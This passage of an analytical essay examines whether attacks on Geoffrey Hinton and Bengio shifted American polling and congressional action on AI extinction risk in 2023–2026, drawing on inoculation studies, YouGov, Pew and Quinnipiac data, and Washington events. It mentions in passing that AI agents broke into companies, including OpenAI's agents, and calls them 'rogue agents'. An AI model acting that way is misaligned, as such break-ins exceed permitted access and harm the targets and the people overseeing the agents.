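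A speaker can also prepare an audience for an attack before it comes, which psychologists call inoculation. In a 2017 experiment with 2,167 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. This raised their estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. Almost all of that gain disappeared if they then saw a petition supposedly signed by thousands of dissenting scientists. A short warning beforehand that some groups use misleading tactics preserved about 6 points of the gain. A longer warning, in which participants learned that the petition's signatures included those of Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, preserved about 13.

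By analogy, someone introducing Hinton could mention the radiology forecast first and explain what went wrong. This would be fair because the audience would hear the fact along with the explanation. A general warning that critics will question his motives would be less fair because, while it might protect him from false charges, it could also teach listeners to ignore reasonable questions about his investments.

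Evidence on how to restore trust is limited even in climate science, where researchers have studied the problem for longer. *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for a large American experiment comparing 20 ways to strengthen trust in climate scientists, states that there is "currently little evidence" on how to do it.

### From invented scientists to famous ones

Barnes and colleagues chose claims on which nobody had an opinion, and their participants knew nothing about Dr Martinez except what they read in the questionnaire. Many people already have a view of AI, and some have heard of Hinton. They should react less to one new fact about him than Barnes's participants did to one about Martinez, and their prior opinions may matter more than the attack, as they did in Gierth and Bromme's study.

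People may also start with a lower opinion of AI researchers than of other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, and found that they viewed AI scientists most negatively. The difference came mainly from a worry about unintended consequences. Hinton shares that worry, which might make people readier to believe him or to blame him.

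An attack on one scientist could change more minds about AI than a similar attack would about the climate, because AI scientists agree less about the danger. Thousands of climate scientists say much the same thing, so a listener who stops trusting one can turn to the others, while someone who loses trust in Hinton can turn to LeCun and hear the opposite.

Most of these experiments also measured opinions within minutes of a single attack, while Hinton's critics have repeated their attacks for years. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested how long a source's reputation influences readers. They gave Yale students several articles, including one about atomic submarines attributed to either Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first the students moved much further towards an article's view when they trusted its source. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently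 because they remembered the argument but no longer connected it with the source.

In 1988 Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues studied the "sleeper effect", in which a message becomes more persuasive over time as the reason to distrust it loses its influence. They showed that the effect appears reliably when people learn that reason after reading the message. Attacks on Hinton usually follow his warnings in the same way. The damage from one attack may therefore fade before the effect of the warning does, which would give critics a reason to keep bringing up his prediction about radiologists.

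## Polls and the conduct of lawmakers

Any effect of the years of attacks on Hinton and Bengio should show up in polls and in how politicians treat the two men. Americans are at least as worried about AI in daily life as they were in 2023, and senators still ask Hinton for advice. Yet when Congress left to campaign for the November 2026 elections, no bill on catastrophic risk was close to becoming law.

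### Questions that pollsters have repeated

The best evidence of change comes from questions that pollsters have asked several times in the same words. The polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The non-partisan Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

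| Year | Very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No figure | 38% |
| 2023 | 46% in April, 43% in November | 52% |
| 2024 | 36% around 1 December | 51% |
| 2025 | 37% in March, 43% in June | 50% |
| 2026 | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September | 52% |

The first figures on AI ending the human race come from YouGov (2023), an unusually large poll of 20,810 adults. YouGov followed it with a smaller poll in November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the 2024 figure from a poll with the same wording, and YouGov (2025) gives both figures for 2025. The split by ideology comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. All the figures on daily life come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly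 wary of AI* (2026).

The ten-point fall between April 2023 and December 2024 is too large to be due to chance. Andreessen, Ng and LeCun made many of their charges in those months, and a critic could attribute the fall to those charges. But concern may have faded simply because warnings about AI got less news coverage. YouGov took its first poll only days after the open letter asking for a pause, when such warnings were all over the news.

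The rise from 37% to 43% in 2025 is less certain. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is about 5.7 points (4 × √2), only slightly less than the 6-point rise.

In Pew's surveys, nearly all the increase in the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI came between 2022 and 2023, and the overall share has hardly changed since. But between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. These changes may have nothing to do with Hinton, since Pew's question covers everything AI does in daily life, and 71% of Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

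YouGov polls volunteers, which can produce badly wrong results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the example of a poll of volunteers in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3%. Changes over time in YouGov's results are probably more reliable than the levels, provided that its volunteers have been unrepresentative in the same way throughout.

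### The polls of autumn 2026

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, after the agent break-ins and Coxon's resignation. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

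The Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it reported that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73% in the headline. Roser describes these people as believing that there is a risk to human survival, but that is a looser reading than it seems. Years earlier, one commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the effective altruism forum, had pointed out that someone who says she is "concerned" in response to YouGov's version may think extinction is likely, or only that it would be terrible.

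Other pollsters have asked how likely extinction is, with very different results. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, completed on 3 June 2026, in which 27% said that humanity would probably go extinct because of AI. The summer's disclosures account for some of the gap between 27% and 73%, but the wording probably accounts for more. Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20%, so a voter who agreed with him completely would tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned and tell Jain's pollsters that extinction was unlikely.

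Headlines also blur how worried the public is. On 16 September, two days after President Trump called the danger a hoax, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. The two reports probably describe the same poll, but seeing a moderate risk is a weaker opinion than fearing the end of humanity.

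Much of the public concern is also about people misusing AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, and that they want to slow its development but not to stop it. Hinton also warns about misuse, so these answers do not contradict him, but they fit his main argument less closely than the 73% suggests.

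Not every poll result changed after the summer's events. In March 2026, 55% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September, after the break-ins and the insiders' warnings, 53% did. People may well think that AI is no worse for their daily lives than it was in spring, and also that a future system could kill them. Opinion had already worsened before the summer in polling by Gallup and Bentley University. Semafor reports that nearly 40% of respondents to their May 2026 survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before, after two years in which opinion had improved.

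### Whom people trust about AI

None of these questions measures trust in Hinton or Bengio. A person can worry about AI without having heard of either man, or think Hinton a crank and still want safety rules. No pollster seems to have published a figure for how many Americans trust the two men, or even recognise their names. Recognition may be low, which would limit the direct effect of attacks on them. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that 53% of adults in March 2026 said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI, compared with 51% in April 2025.

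The closest thing to such a poll is YouGov (2026), which told people about Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. In the same poll, 54% agreed with Altman that AI would change jobs much as earlier technologies had. The two claims are too different for these results to show that Americans trust Altman more than Yudkowsky. Hinton would not accept Yudkowsky's claim either, since he thinks people may be able to build a superintelligence that cares about them.

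Evidence about company leaders is much better, and it shows little trust in them. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. In the Gallup survey, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Lahiri, 2026) describes similar distrust of technology executives on both sides of the Atlantic.

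Politicians do little better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In a late 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, only about a quarter of Americans regarded government leaders and regulators as trusted voices on AI.

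Scientists in general remain far more popular than any of these groups. In October 2024, 76% of Americans told Pew that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. Pew Research Center (2026) puts the figure for business leaders at 40% in the same survey and 36% a year later. The figure for scientists had been 73% in 2023, so confidence in them did not fall in the first full year of the attacks on Hinton and Bengio. However, Pew's respondents were probably thinking of medicine and climate at least as much as AI, and people view AI scientists less favourably than others.

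It is not known whether that view has worsened. In February 2024 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024) asked half of a panel about "scientists working on artificial intelligence" and the other half about scientists in general. The survey came nine months after Hinton left Google, and there is no earlier reading to compare it with. The phrase about AI scientists also covers both Bengio and OpenAI's staff, so a respondent who distrusts OpenAI might rate all AI scientists lower.

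People who distrust executives do not necessarily trust independent scientists. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter rules, found that people who knew least about what AI can do were more likely to rely on the companies for guidance on how to develop it. Critics who call Hinton out of touch could therefore leave part of the public relying on the executives it says it distrusts, though nobody has tested this by following the same respondents over time.

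### Washington in September 2026

Hinton has kept his access to politicians. The record of one month shows what that access was worth, and which charges politicians took up.

By 4 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI temporarily. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). The ban resembles the call that Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed in October 2025, but the pause goes further than Hinton's position, since he thinks a halt is unrealistic.

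Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, gave the bill no chance of passing. Twenty representatives had written to House Speaker Mike Johnson asking for open hearings on the Hugging Face break-in, and one congressional employee told her that the requests had vanished "into the August recess void". The House had one working week left before November, and members also had a budget bill, a war with Iran and their own campaigns to think about. Irwin quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya calling the alarm "another Covid hoax", but does not present this as a reason for the delay.

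Coxon resigned from Anthropic four days later. Curi (2026) reports in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that Sanders cited Coxon's post in a letter inviting all senators to a private briefing. On 12 September Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and Altman and Musk agreed within hours.

Trump answered on 14 September. In one post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). In another, quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and likened it to the investigation of his links with Russia and to his two impeachments. He promised that "brilliantly run Destructive Forces"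 would not stop AI while he was president.

Trump named no scientist, but by calling the warning a hoax he accused everyone who gives it of dishonesty. He offered nothing a reader could check to support the accusation. His one argument was to ask when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Andreessen had argued the opposite in 2023, saying that company chiefs want regulation because it would make them richer, and the two theories cannot both be true of the same executives.

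Hinton briefed senators two days later. He told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures, Ma reports. He later told the *Atlantic* that his comparison with the Food and Drug Administration had resonated with the lawmakers. He also said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. The meeting was closed, so the lawmakers' reaction is known here only from Hinton, who may have misjudged it. The senator who invited him already wanted a pause, so the invitation is weak evidence of his standing with anyone who disagreed with him.

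In the same week several lawmakers did call for action, citing recent events. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders in a letter for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. They wrote that the summer's break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about what rogue agents could do. Another Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, wanted a special session of Congress. A bipartisan pair in the House promoted a bill requiring developers to keep a "kill switch", and a second pair promoted a national framework for advanced models.

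The most promising negotiations, in the Senate Commerce Committee, had stopped by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, and his Democratic partner, Amy Klobuchar, both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said that the two sides did not yet agree on the text and that he was "frustrated by that". OpenAI had supported the talks more than any other company. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself. So some of the resistance came from people who take the risk of catastrophe very seriously.

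Trump's tone then softened. Reuters reported in early November that he had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He still opposed strict rules after he had stopped claiming that there was nothing to regulate, which suggests that this claim was never his main reason for opposing them.

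### The reasons politicians gave

Trump is the only politician in these reports who repeated anything like a charge against the people giving the warnings, although his White House also reposted the line about "Americanism, not effective altruism". No member of Congress quoted in them called Hinton guilty, old, self-interested or a poor forecaster. In 2024 Pelosi called California's SB 1047 "ill informed", which is closer to such a charge than anything members of Congress said in September 2026.

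Johnson defended doing nothing by telling CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", and that Congress should not "smother American innovation". He was objecting to a policy rather than a person, but competition with China seems to matter more to him than to voters. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it should be a high priority, while eight in ten thought human control should be.

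Johnson wanted Congress to meet the heads of the AI companies instead. Three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in them, but a Speaker who believes that only they understand the technology may see no alternative. The charge that scientists like Hinton no longer know the field could have done some harm here without any politician repeating it, though there is no direct evidence that it did. By that weekend Amodei, Altman and Musk were also asking for more caution, so Congress would have heard the warning from executives too.

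### Separating the attacks from everything else

Measuring the effect of the attacks requires knowing what would have happened without them. Several other things changed in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, chief executives had joined the warnings, industry groups were lobbying, and the rivalry with China gave politicians a reason to wait. A poll measures only the combined effect of these influences. Suppose the break-ins and the executives' warnings raised public concern by 20 points and the attacks lowered it by 10. Polls would show a rise of 10 points, the same as if the break-ins and warnings had raised concern by 10 points and the attacks had done nothing.

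High concern therefore does not prove that the attacks failed. They may have kept it from going higher.

One way around the problem is to compare people who heard more of the attacks with people who heard fewer. In YouGov's polling, concern about the end of humanity rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 and fell by 1 point among conservatives, who are more likely to follow Andreessen, Sacks and Trump. If concern would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the attacks left it 20 points lower among conservatives than it would have been.

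That assumption is hard to defend. Trump returned to the White House in 2025 and embraced the AI industry, which gave liberals a new reason to distrust it and conservatives a new reason not to. Many conservatives may also share his view of the race with China. The divide is wide on related questions too. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Party loyalty could produce a gap that large even if critics had never mentioned Hinton.

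Britain offers another comparison, because Britons read many of the same warnings but have different politicians. After six years of asking, YouGov (2023) found a sudden 10-point increase in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov linked the increase to the arrival of ChatGPT and the one-sentence statement on extinction. The American series began only after the pause letter, so it cannot show whether the same thing happened in the United States. In September 2026 concern was rising in Britain again, after what YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* calls a week of warnings. Because Trump and Johnson hold no office in Britain, this rise points to the warnings and the break-ins as the cause. It does not isolate the effect of the rhetorical attacks, because Britons can read Huang and LeCun as easily as Americans can.

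The stalled bills are even weaker evidence that the attacks succeeded. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and Solender notes that Congress has not passed several large bipartisan laws in quick succession for years. It usually does so only after a crisis, as when it passed laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. With a few working days left before an election, a bill on AI would probably have stalled whatever senators thought of Hinton.

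Congress stalled even though most Americans wanted more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that in the summer of 2026, 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In September, 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

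Few voters treated AI as urgent. In Jain's poll, only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI would probably end humanity left it off their list, and they made up a quarter of all voters. A politician who ignores these voters' concerns about AI loses few of their votes.

Attacks on the scientists might have their greatest effect on whether voters treat AI as a priority. Making the subject sound like a quarrel among eccentrics may be enough to persuade a voter to leave it until later, even if she still thinks there is some danger. A pollster could test this by asking the same people, before and after a prominent attack, whether they trust Hinton, how likely they think a catastrophe is and how high they rank AI among their concerns. No such survey appears to exist.
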